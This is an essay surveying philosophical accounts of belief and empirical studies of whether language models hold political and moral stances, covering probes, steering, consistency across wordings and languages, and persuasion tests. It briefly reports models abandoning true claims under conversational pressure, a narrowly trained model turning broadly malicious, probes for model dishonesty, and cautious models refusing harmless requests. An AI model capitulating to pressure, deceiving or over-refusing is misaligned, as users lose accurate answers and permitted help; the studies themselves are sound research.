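On representational accounts such as Fodor's, someone who believes that the protest was violent has an inner state that stands for this claim and guides what they say and do. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out what such a state would have to be like in a language model.

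The usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on a language model. To learn whether a person thinks P more likely than Q, an economist can offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a mark by which it distinguishes true sentences from false ones and which it uses to produce its output. The usual instrument is a probe, a small separate program that receives part of the model's internal activity, but not the sentence itself, and classifies the sentence as true or false.

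Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The first is accuracy. The probe's readings should be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Someone learning to interpret an unknown language likewise starts with simple claims, such as whether it is raining, and leaves monetary policy for later. Researchers therefore can't test accuracy with disputed claims. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", which they would exclude from the test set even though we would like to know a model's stance on it.

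The second condition is coherence. If the reading for "Paris is in France" is high, the reading for its negation should be low, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the reading. Probes have failed this condition. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe that had scored above 80 per cent on a set of common facts. After they added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the level of chance.

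Uniformity, the third condition, requires the same way of reading the state to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against it. In a study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, the pattern of activity that separated true from false sentences about cities seemed to change when the sentences were negated.

The last condition is use, meaning that the state has to affect the model's output in the way a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it recommends the newspaper. This change would be evidence that the model had been using the state.

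To find out whether a chatbot believes that the protest was violent, researchers would train a probe on settled facts, check it against the four conditions, and apply it to the disputed sentence. The last step relies entirely on uniformity and is the weakest part of the method. Many properties coincide with truth on a set of settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein mention one such property, being believed by most Westerners. A probe that tracked this property would classify sentences about capitals and penguins correctly, but on the sentence about country B it would track Western opinion, which researchers could mistake for the model's belief.

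A stance also involves more than these conditions cover. They concern a model at a single time, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable, but a stance has to last over time. A mark for truth may also suit "The protest was violent" better than "The protesters deserved support", because the second claim depends partly on values.

Another approach requires dispositions to act as well as inner representations. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein examine both, and ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive, but say the data are not decisive.

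### A pattern in what someone says and does

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Eric Schwitzgebel treats believing something as being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, so he thinks the search for an inner state is a mistake. He compares belief to extraversion. Extraverts have brains that make them sociable, but being an extravert is just having the right dispositions. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, for example, will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. An alien with all the same tendencies would have the same belief, even if its internal organs were quite different.

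Some of these tendencies are conscious experiences, such as the feeling of revulsion, and Schwitzgebel thinks that full belief includes them. Since nobody knows how to settle whether a machine is conscious, he introduces "belief*", with an asterisk, for the rest of the pattern. His conditions for language models are easy to apply to the protest. A model believes* that it was violent if it

- consistently says so when someone asks directly;
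- often says so, or something that fits with it, when another topic makes it relevant, such as a request for travel advice;
- rarely denies it or professes not to know;
- commonly draws the obvious consequences when they matter, for example that shops on the route may have suffered damage;
- continues to do all this until new evidence against the claim appears.

Schwitzgebel judged that the models of March 2025 did not generally meet these conditions. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes expressed no preference unless he pressed it. But he found models stable enough for belief* on widely known facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. He expected the situation to change quickly, and later models may well do better. A model's answers to a political question might vary like its answers about waffles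 or stay stable like its answers about Paris, and only repeated testing can show which.

An unstable answer doesn't always mean that the model lacks a belief. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a "robustness strategy", in which a sceptic infers that a model lacks an ability because it fails some versions of a task. The inference is good only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. Models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but a model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, so the failure has more to do with how it receives the word than with how well it counts. Similarly, a chatbot that called the protest peaceful only when the user misspelt the city's name might just have trouble with the spelling. If it did so whenever the user seemed to sympathise with the marchers, the case for a belief about the protest would be much weaker.

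Interpretationists also start from behaviour, but they give priority to how an observer makes sense of it. Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to assume a speaker is mostly right about the world and mostly consistent, since otherwise the interpreter could not understand the speaker's words. Daniel Dennett used "the intentional stance" to mean treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. "Stance" here refers to the observer's approach, not to a position on a disputed question. On Dennett's view, a system has the beliefs we attribute to it if attributing them lets us predict its behaviour efficiently and reliably.

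The thermostat does badly on this test because "it switches the heating on below 19 degrees" already predicts everything it does. A chatbot is too complicated for anyone to predict its next paragraph by working through billions of multiplications. "It thinks the protest was violent" might predict how it will answer a hundred different requests, but so might the shorter description "it uses the word 'violent' in connection with country B". An interpretationist would therefore want requests for which the two descriptions predict different answers. For example, if a user asks which injured people could claim compensation as bystanders, the model might reason from the supposed violence without using the word.

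Shanahan accepts the intentional stance as a manner of speaking. People say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, which is harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to reproach the phone. He reserves belief in the full sense for things that can correct what they say by checking it against the world. An encyclopaedia contains the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda but doesn't believe it, and in his view neither does a bare model. His later note gives the example of a pot that may or may not contain water. A person can walk over, look in and report back, but a simple chatbot can't.

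Shanahan thinks the word "belief" needs fewer and fewer caveats as developers add images, web searches, the ability to run programs and finally a robot body. Many chatbots can now search the web, so they are already some way up this scale. One that looked up reports of the protest and revised its description would have a better claim to a belief than one that repeated its training data whatever it found. People rely on reports too, since few of us could inspect the streets of country B ourselves. But Shanahan argues that we learned to use and check reports in a world we share with other people, unlike a model that has only read about that world.

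David Chalmers offers a way to describe chatbots without settling whether they have beliefs. A system has a "quasi-belief" that the protest was violent if it can be interpreted, from its behaviour, as believing this. Interpretationists use the same condition for belief, but Chalmers doesn't claim that meeting it amounts to believing. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". Even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the rooms it cleans, has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat.

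Quasi-beliefs are useful for reporting results because a system needs little to have one. A deflationist and an inflationist can agree that a chatbot quasi-believes a protest was violent, and then test how far this quasi-belief extends. But someone who says that a chatbot has no political opinions probably isn't denying that it has them in the weak sense that a vacuum cleaner does.

Congdon objects that the notion of quasi-belief may still not fit chatbots well. If he tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once. He thinks something a single prompt can reverse is better described as a prediction that depends heavily on context. He grants that some preferences persist across a family of models, such as Claude models' support for animal welfare, but considers them rare.

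The objection is weaker than it seems, because people can also play a villain on request, and nobody concludes that they had no beliefs beforehand. What people say when asked to pretend is poor evidence of what they think. There would be a stronger case against the chatbot holding a stance if its description of the protest reversed without any request to pretend, for example because the user mentioned working for the police in their first message.

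### Answering for what one has said

Accounts of belief don't cover positions that people take without believing them. The spokesperson doesn't believe that the protest was a riot, but in a clear sense she has taken the position that it was.

Robert Brandom's theory of assertion in *Making It Explicit* (1994) explains this sense. To assert something, on his view, is to take on a commitment. Other people may then ask the speaker for reasons, rely on the claim in their own reasoning, and hold the speaker to whatever follows from it. People in a conversation keep score of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things hasn't made a claim, because it doesn't treat "red" as a reason for "coloured" or against "green". On this account, the leaflet commits the party that issued it, and the spokesperson has a stance but the actor doesn't, whatever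 either of them privately thinks.

A chatbot can do much of this. If a user asks why it called the protest violent, it can give reasons, accept a consequence it had overlooked, or withdraw the claim. Within one conversation, the model still has access to the earlier text, so a user can hold it to what it said. In a new conversation, it has no record of its earlier claims unless the product stores a memory. The spokesperson, by contrast, still has to answer on Tuesday for what was said at Monday's briefing. It is also unclear whether the chatbot or its maker has to answer for the claim.

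A deflationist can object at an earlier point, by denying that a model's words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. If so, a chatbot that displays "The protest was violent" has made no claim that anyone could hold it to. The sentence would be like marks in the sand that happened to spell words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also defend the argument against the reply that a model's words inherit their meaning from human speakers. Brandom's followers would probably reject the first premise, since he explains meaning by the rules of giving and asking for reasons rather than starting from intentions. But they would still have to show that a chatbot takes part in that practice rather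 than merely producing text that looks as if it does.

Linguists use "stance" for something more easily observed. In "The Stance Triangle" (2007), John Du Bois describes stance-taking as a public act with three sides. By evaluating something, a speaker takes a position and aligns with or against someone else. Suppose a user writes that the police behaved disgracefully at the protest, and the chatbot replies, "Yes, it was appalling." The chatbot has evaluated the police's behaviour, taken a critical position and sided with the user. A linguist can record all this from the transcript without deciding whether the model has a mind, although Du Bois was writing about social actors, and a deflationist may deny that a chatbot is one.

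In linguistics, taking a stance is an act that may last for one sentence, and chatbots routinely produce language that meets this definition. But if a chatbot sides with protest marchers and an hour later agrees with a police officer that they got what they deserved, it has expressed two opposite stances and kept to neither. Someone who accuses a chatbot of being partisan usually means that it has a more lasting stance.

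### What the stance would belong to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers concludes that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to a thread, a series of processing steps that each receive the record of the conversation from the step before. He rejects the model itself because its weights are only numbers until a computer runs them. He also rejects the computer, because a company may spread one conversation over many machines, each of which is also serving other people. The company may even switch models partway through, and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, reports that Chalmers compares this entity to the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which also runs on machines around the world and which we still regard as a real virtual object.

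If threads are what hold political stances, a popular chatbot is a very large number of short-lived holders. "The chatbot favours country B's government" would then describe a population, like "This town votes conservative", and could be true even if some threads favoured the opposition. A single transcript would be about as informative about the chatbot as one resident is about the town.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same engineering. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his example of a conversation in which one step might run in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. Nothing continues from step to step except the text, so Birch calls the impression of a lasting companion an illusion. Keeling and Street disagree. They think the character exists in the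 conversation, where the user and the model each adapt to what they expect of the other, so it can survive a change of machine.

### A character that never leaves the stage

Many people who accept all these distinctions would still say that a chatbot is only playing a character. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that we can safely use everyday psychological words for chatbots if we regard their behaviour as role play. We can then say that the assistant persona "thinks" the protest was violent, just as we say Hamlet thinks his uncle is a murderer.

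Keeling and Street test the comparison with a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which players act out characters in an invented world. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who snaps at bards, and Callum plays Cadenza, a subservient bard who answers every question with a treatise on the meaning of life. We can predict much of the game from what the Queen wants and believes. Keeling and Street still deny that the Queen has a mind, because an explanation with two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, is simpler and more reliable than one that adds minds for the Queen and Cadenza. The players' minds also explain events outside the game, such as Roberta getting up when the doorbell rings.

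In a conversation with a chatbot, it is much less clear who corresponds to Roberta. One suggestion is that the user supplies both sides, like the castaway in *Cast Away* who talks to a volleyball. But a chatbot writes half the conversation, whereas the volleyball does nothing that we need beliefs to predict. Another suggestion is that the model has a mind of its own and is acting, which would give a deflationist little support. Keeling and Street conclude that it is plausible to credit the character itself with beliefs and desires, but their defence assumes that something like Dennett's view is correct, and they don't argue for that view.

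The assistant persona also differs from the actor in that it almost never steps out of its role. We can tell an actor's role from his opinions because he stops performing when he leaves the stage. But suppose the persona describes the protest as violent in nearly every conversation, whoever is asking and whatever the task. The remaining signs that it is only playing a role would be an inner state at odds with its words, like the spokesperson's private view, or a position that collapses under mild pressure. If researchers looked for both and found neither, the claim that the persona is only playing would predict nothing that the claim that it holds the view does not. People acquire some of their convictions in the same way. A young lawyer may begin by acting impartial because the job requires it, and after thirty years as a judge may have no other attitude.

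Researchers have begun to look for the first of these signs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, play 15 characters with outdated beliefs, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the character would probably have accepted, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They then used probes to score the statements on a scale from 0, the model's average for false sentences, to 1, its average for true ones.

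Getting the model to speak in character was easy. It identified itself as the character every time when given only a written instruction, and 98 per cent of the time after training on 300 answers in the character's voice. But training on those answers raised the score of the outdated statements by only 0.05, and the model stood by just 14 per cent of them when the researchers replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree". In a more thorough method, the researchers trained the model on a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then on the character's descriptions of itself. This raised the score by 0.12, and the model stood by 62 per cent of the statements.

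Sturgeon and colleagues compared these results with a model that narrow training had made broadly malicious. Its inner readings for falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators rose by 0.28, and it defended 56 per cent of the statements in its own version of the test. The thoroughly trained characters defended their claims about as firmly, although their inner readings had moved less than half as far. A dispositional account would put these characters close to belief, while a representational account would put them well short of it.

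These results suggest that not every persona is the same kind of pretence. Instructing a model to adopt a persona seems to leave its probe readings largely unchanged, while longer training changes them more. The assistant persona comes from extensive post-training, so it may be less of a pretence than the Darwin persona was. However, the statements concerned matters on which the model had already learned the modern answer, and disputed political claims may not behave in the same way. Sturgeon and colleagues also use "belief" only as shorthand, and acknowledge that their probes may track something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

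A deflationist has a good reply to the argument from persistence. Playing a part requires a player, so if nobody is behind the persona, no part is being played. A newspaper may keep the same tone for a century while its entire staff changes, and we don't suppose that the tone has opinions. Training also explains why the persona is steady. Shanahan imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half detests. A model fresh from pre-training might complete "Boris Frump is a" with lavish praise or an obscenity. If developers tell their raters to favour neutral answers, the trained model will write something like "a well-known politician". For Shanahan, the trained model is still a model of likely words, now skewed towards those that raters approve of, and its completion is no more an opinion of Frump than before.

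The strength of this reply depends on the account of belief. A representationalist can accept it until someone finds the right inner state, because repeating a sentence in a million conversations doesn't create one. For Schwitzgebel, a sufficiently broad and stable pattern would be a belief* even if raters produced it, because its history doesn't matter. The newspaper's tone would fail his conditions, since a tone doesn't answer questions or draw consequences. On Brandom's account, the persona would have to be able to owe people reasons, and neither its steadiness nor a probe can establish that.

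Each account therefore calls for different evidence that a chatbot holds the stance that the protest in country B was violent:

| Account | Evidence for the stance | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner representation | One internal state passes the tests of accuracy, coherence and uniformity, and altering it changes news summaries, quizzes and stories together. | Separate states lie behind separate tasks, or the probe turns out to track what most people say. |
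| Dispositions (belief*) | The model says so when asked, relies on it in related tasks, draws the consequences and keeps to it until new evidence appears. | Its answers change with the wording or with the user's apparent politics, and nothing else explains the change. |
| Interpretation | Attributing the view predicts replies to new kinds of request better than a list of verbal habits does. | The list of habits predicts them equally well. |
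| Quasi-belief | The same behaviour as for interpretation, with no claim that the belief is genuine. | The behaviour has no consistent core to interpret. |
| Belief in Shanahan's full sense | The system checks the claim against the world and revises it when the facts require. | It gives the same answer whatever it finds. |
| Commitment | It gives reasons, accepts what follows, and stands by the claim or openly withdraws it, in later conversations too. | Nothing it said before binds it, or its words make no claim at all. |
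| Public stance-taking | A reply evaluates the protest, takes up a position and sides with or against someone. | The reply only reports what others have said. |
| Holding a view rather than playing a role | The view persists when nobody has asked for pretence, and no inner state contradicts it. | It disappears when the instruction to play a character does, or inner readings contradict it. |

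## What tests of models' political and moral opinions show

The simplest way to find out whether a chatbot has political opinions is to ask it. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and co-authors used American opinion polls to build OpinionQA, a test that compares a language model's multiple-choice answers with those of various groups of Americans. Other researchers used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on a left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several such studies, which found that widely used models leaned left and libertarian.

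Multiple-choice tests measure models' opinions poorly, partly because models tend to favour options in certain positions on the list. In 2024 Paul Röttger and co-authors found that models answered the Political Compass differently when they could reply in their own words. A score near the centre is also ambiguous, because random answers would produce one too. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that the smallest models often score near the centre because their answers hardly depend on the content of the statements.

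Researchers have since reworded the questions, challenged the models' answers and set realistic writing tasks, and a few have examined the models' internal workings. Most of this work studies behaviour, which is direct evidence of belief on dispositional and interpretationist accounts but only indirect evidence on representationalist ones.

### The same question in other words

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, including Kashmir, Crimea, Tibet and women's rights. They put each question in three wordings and took the majority answer. In 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, at least one wording produced the opposite answer. In the other 174, or 81 per cent, the model took the same side each time.

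The changes were concentrated in a few issues and models. Eight of the nine models changed their answers with the wording on whether India or Pakistan is in the right on Kashmir, but none did on equal rights for women. GPT-5 changed its answer on one issue and Mistral-7B, a much smaller and older model, on 11. These figures may overstate the effect of wording, because the researchers collected only one answer per wording, at a setting that makes the choice of tokens fairly random. Some answers might have changed even if the researchers had repeated the same question.

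Alali and colleagues then made the test harder by adding a one-sentence argument for the other side, giving arguments for both sides, reversing the question, and putting 18 of the issues to the models in the languages of the countries concerned. Stances survived all of these changes in 118 of the 216 cases, or 55 per cent. On a dispositional account, the models would have stances in roughly those cases. An interpretationist could attribute stances in more cases, since a view that predicts most of a model's answers is still useful if one unusual prompt reverses it.

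Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) ran an easier test in *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*. They asked ten models, all now superseded, every question in a survey of 20 topics five times in the same words. The models scored between 0.89 and 0.99 for consistency, where 1 means identical answers every time.

They also measured how strong and how consistent the answers were. On topics with two sides, each answer gets a number from −1 to 1 according to which side it favours and how strongly. "Non-neutrality" is the average of these numbers, ignoring their signs, and "consistency" is 1 minus their standard deviation across the questions on a topic. If a model scores 0.5 on all four questions, its non-neutrality is 0.5 and its consistency is 1. If it scores 1, 1, −1 and −1, its non-neutrality is 1 and its consistency is 0, because its answers are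 strong but split evenly between the two sides.

Llama 3.3 70B came closest to answering strongly without taking a consistent side. It repeated its answers almost perfectly (0.99) and gave the strongest answers of the ten models (0.79), but it was the least consistent within topics (0.36). Models with stronger answers were generally less consistent, partly because a model that always answers "neutral" cannot contradict itself.

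The models' answers strongly and consistently favoured women's rights and environmental protection. Their answers on free speech were also strong, but some favoured freer speech and others favoured limits on it. These views may be compatible, because a person can think that political correctness has gone too far and still support some limits on speech. But the split suggests that we should ask about a model's stance on a particular question before asking about its ideology.

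Kour and colleagues told ten models to reason in writing before answering, which might make a model's answers steadier if it had a settled view that it expressed carelessly. Reliability fell slightly in nine of the ten. The extra reasoning had no consistent effect on the strength of the answers, which rose from 0.45 to 0.64 for GPT-4o and fell from 0.79 to 0.69 for Llama 3.3.

People's survey answers also depend on wording. In an American experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg found that far more people would refuse to "allow" public speeches against democracy than would "forbid" them, although the two policies are the same. We don't usually conclude that Americans had no opinion about such speeches. But each respondent heard only one wording, so Rugg could compare only group averages, and many respondents might have given the same verdict either way. Researchers can test a model more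 strictly than people are usually tested, by giving it both wordings in separate conversations so that it can't remember its earlier answer.

### Arguing back

People usually defend their opinions. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Do Words Reflect Beliefs?*, call a model's capacity to do this consistently "belief depth". They recorded whether each of 12 models agreed with the 19 economic statements from the Political Compass. They then presented each statement again with a short argument for or against it, usually a rhetorical question, such as one about putting profit before people. They labelled the belief "true" if the model's answer stayed the same and "pretending" if it changed.

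Kabir and colleagues found that, without instructions, left-leaning models kept their answers under challenge in 48 per cent of cases and right-leaning models in 58 per cent. They also report that up to 95 per cent of left-leaning models' responses remained consistent, using a more lenient measure that combined this run with two others, one with the model playing a left-winger and one with it playing a right-winger. A model counted as consistent on a statement if it held firm in at least one run and never held firm on opposite sides, so it could defend higher taxes in one run, give way in the other two, and still count. Most of the 12 models were small, and all are now superseded.

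The answers that changed tended to be those the model was already uncertain about. To measure uncertainty, the researchers collected several answers to the same statement, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. Entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same and about 1.10 if they divide evenly among three meanings. At best, an answer that later changed had higher entropy than one that did not in 78 per cent of comparisons. This fits a dispositional account, on which the weakness of a weakly held view should be apparent in more than one way.

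Kabir and colleagues contrast the models with people, who they say develop predictable stances across related issues. They cite a 1964 essay by the political scientist Philip Converse, which is better known for nearly the opposite claim. Converse argued that much of the American public lacked such connected opinions, and that on some questions many people's answers changed between interviews almost as if at random. He concluded that many respondents had no real opinion on those questions. By the same standard, a model that gives way half the time may have no opinion on the statement, but the same would be true of many people.

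Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, applied much heavier pressure to claims that hardly anyone disputes, such as that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. In conversations of up to 20 turns, they appealed to friendship, argued that the model only repeats its training data, used its earlier concessions against it and criticised its style of arguing.

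The older models typically gave way within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones resisted appeals to friendship but yielded to philosophical arguments. They conceded that they could not verify their own training, then conceded that this applied to the claim under discussion, and finally abandoned the claim. Sokol and colleagues reported in a supplement to an earlier version of the paper that newer flagship models resisted on all five claims, but in the revised version every model eventually gives way.

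A model failed on a claim if it denied the claim or suspended judgement in even one of five runs. A model that abandons a claim in 10 per cent of runs would therefore have about a 41 per cent chance of failing on it (1 − 0.9⁵). The results show that the models can be brought to abandon these claims, but not how often they do. Sokol and colleagues did not try their script on people, and they deliberately left out political and moral claims.

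Models' failure to hold on to arithmetic doesn't show that they have no political stances. The same reasoning would imply that they have no position on whether 2 + 2 = 4, yet they give the right answer in almost every ordinary conversation. An interpretationist will predict a model's sums much better by assuming it has this belief than by assuming it doesn't. The results are stronger evidence against stances on Schwitzgebel's account, which requires a believer to keep to a claim until new evidence appears. A remark like "You only repeat your training data" doesn't meet that requirement, because it is not evidence about the shape of the Earth.

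A representationalist would want to know whether the model's internal representation of truth changes when its words do, which Sokol and colleagues suggest testing in a future experiment. If the representation stayed the same while the model wrote that the Earth is flat, the model would resemble the ministry spokesperson whose diary contradicts her briefing.

### Political slant in ordinary writing

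Users are more likely to ask a chatbot who someone is than to have it fill in a political questionnaire. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) imitated such requests by asking 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The prompt amounted to "Tell me about Edward Snowden" and did not mention opinions. In a fresh conversation, the same model then read the description and rated how it portrayed the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

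The ratings depended on both the language and the model's region of origin. Chinese models writing in Chinese rated leaders of the Soviet Union, North Korea, Russia and China more favourably than American models writing in English did. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists more favourably. All 19 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced them.

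Each model rated its own text, so a low score could mean that it wrote harshly about a person or that it read a neutral text as harsh. Buyl and colleagues also compared the models with one another, not with a neutral standard. Their results show which models lean further in a given direction than others, but not which model, if any, is neutral.

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested four models, since replaced by newer ones, on the texts they wrote instead of by self-rating. It combined 60 political issues, half about the United States and half about China, with 100 templates for writing tasks, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel. With three framings of each issue and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts per model. The researchers checked the stance classifications of a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against those of human annotators on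 500 examples, then used it to classify every text.

The table gives the percentages of texts about China-related issues that were wholly or mostly favourable and wholly or mostly critical. The rest were neutral or refusals.

| Model | English: favourable | English: critical | Chinese: favourable | Chinese: critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11.2 | 33.4 | 31.3 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 11.9 | 39.7 | 22.0 | 32.6 |
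| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 16.1 | 34.1 | 38.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 12.8 | 27.1 | 39.0 | 10.8 |

All four models wrote more critical than favourable texts in English. In Chinese, only Llama-3.3 did, and the other three wrote more favourable than critical ones. The high level of criticism in English may partly reflect the choice of topics, since Lim and Röttger took the China-related issues, which included cyber-espionage and censorship, from American news. But the topics were the same in both languages, so they can't explain the difference between the English and Chinese results.

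On issues concerning the United States, switching to Chinese raised the share of critical texts from about 19 to 30 per cent for both Chinese models and slightly lowered it for both American ones. Across all issues, language made somewhat more difference than the model's origin. The average distance between the distributions of stances was 0.066 for language and 0.056 for origin, where zero means identical distributions.

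Other studies have also found that models' answers vary with the language used. Alali and colleagues report that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language they were using. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages and found that their answers were most left-libertarian in English.

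### What a change of language shows

Neutral texts were the largest group in DeepSeek-V3's writing about China in both English and Chinese, but critical texts outnumbered favourable ones in English, and the reverse was true in Chinese. Schwitzgebel's conditions support the inference that the model had no stance on China, because the balance shifted with the language, and a change of language is not new evidence. At most, the model had two narrower dispositions, one for each language.

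For an interpretationist, whether the model has a view depends on which description of it predicts more. "It sympathises with China when it writes Chinese" predicts its texts fairly well, but "it writes about politics much as the press in that language does" might predict the same texts and many others unrelated to China. If so, there is little reason to say the model also has a view. Training could easily produce such a pattern, as in the earlier example of a model that learned to tell two newspapers apart.

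A representationalist would leave the question open, because the 36,000 prompts can't distinguish between three possibilities. A single inner assessment of China's government might underlie the texts in both languages, with the language affecting only how much of it is expressed. There might instead be a separate assessment for each language, or none at all.

The change looks worst if a stance is a commitment. A minister who praises a treaty in French and condemns it in English has made incompatible claims, and journalists can ask which one he stands by. It would be a poor defence to say that his position depends on context. But a charge of contradiction requires one speaker to have made both claims. If each conversation involves a different entity, as Chalmers thinks, then two entities have disagreed and neither has contradicted itself. Someone who speaks only of quasi-beliefs can likewise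 simply say that the model quasi-believes different things in different contexts.

### From a general outlook to conduct

Opinions on single issues may depend on broader assumptions about the world. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave two surveys from human psychology to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the newest models in the studies described here. One survey has 18 items about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and the researchers could compare the models' answers with those of 5,171 adults. The other has 42 questions on subjects such as human nature, knowledge and society.

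As a group, the models described the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than the human sample did, although Claude Opus 5 was close to the human average on everything except "alive". The human sample was self-selected and mostly American, so this comparison doesn't extend to people in general. In the longer survey, the eight models agreed on about half of the positions, including that the social and political order is unjust. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed collectivism.

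The researchers then assigned the models roles, such as philosopher or tax accountant. The roles hardly changed the answers about whether the world is good or safe, but they changed many positions in the longer survey. On a dispositional account of belief, the assumptions about the world are therefore better candidates for beliefs than the positions that changed with the role. Neither kind is fixed, however, since a conversation of 60 messages between two copies of the same model changed the answers to both surveys.

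Post-training can change a model's answers, which is evidence against the idea that models only echo the average of their training text. In a comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, the pre-trained version scored within the human range for "good", "safe" and "alive", while the post-trained version scored below that range on all three. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that training the model to anticipate harm may have made its descriptions of the world gloomier, but with only one pair of models they couldn't establish which part of post-training was responsible.

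If these answers express beliefs, those beliefs should also affect what a model does. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the models harmful requests under various instructions and compared the changes in their replies with the changes in their survey answers. A shift towards moral relativism was correlated with more safe replies (0.66) but also with more refusals of harmless requests (0.53), so both may just reflect greater caution. The researchers accept that the "beliefs" they study may only be quasi-beliefs in Chalmers's sense.

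There is even less evidence that a model's professed political opinions match its conduct. Buyl and colleagues, and Lim and Röttger, measured slant in models' writing but didn't compare it with the same models' answers to a political questionnaire. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between two profiles and check whether the attribute named in a model's answers as mattering most is the one that drove its choices. A political version of this design could help. It might vary the party, country and record of two imaginary candidates for a grant, and compare the model's choices with its stated principles.

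### Looking for the opinion inside

A representationalist wants to find the state that produces a model's political answers. Tam (2026) looked for such a state in *The Amplifying Mirror*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. She ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the model and trained probes to distinguish Republicans from Democrats using its internal activity. In the earliest of the model's 32 layers, the probes did little better than chance. By layer 18, a probe given one tweet from each party could pick out the Republican's about 94 per cent of the time.

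Tam then altered the activity at that layer while the model completed 150 political sentences. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with a promise of fairer healthcare for every American when she pushed the activity in the Democratic direction, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when she pushed it in the Republican direction. The state the probe found therefore affects what the model writes, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for a belief.

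Tam concludes that partisan bias is a feature of the model that researchers can precisely locate and steer, but her results support a narrower claim. She trained the probe on the party of each tweet's author, so it may have found the model's representation of how Republicans and Democrats write. A system that simulates both sides needs such a representation even if it favours neither. Many of the altered completions read like changes of voice and include invented quotations from real politicians. The completions of "Repealing Obamacare would" opposed repeal whichever way she steered the model. One version quoted a Democratic senator, and the other cited medical associations.

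She also removed the partisan component. The model's description of Bernie Sanders became a bland biography, but its sentence about Medicare for All was conservative and its sentence about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. At least part of what makes this model lean one way by default must therefore lie outside that component. Tam acknowledges that it may be spread through the weights or come back in later layers.

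*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* reports a similar intervention on attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Altering certain heads shifted the models' political answers in several languages and across paraphrases. This is closer to what a representational account requires, because unrelated wording habits would be unlikely to shift together. The result shows that researchers can install a leaning through these heads, but the model's usual answers might still have another source.

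Kabir and colleagues tried to detect when models were pretending to hold a political view, using a method that reads a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. They expected more of these signs when a left-leaning model argued for right-wing positions, but the readings did not reliably separate the sincere cases from the pretended ones. Perhaps the models had no view of their own that contradicted what they argued, or perhaps the method detects lies but not play-acting.

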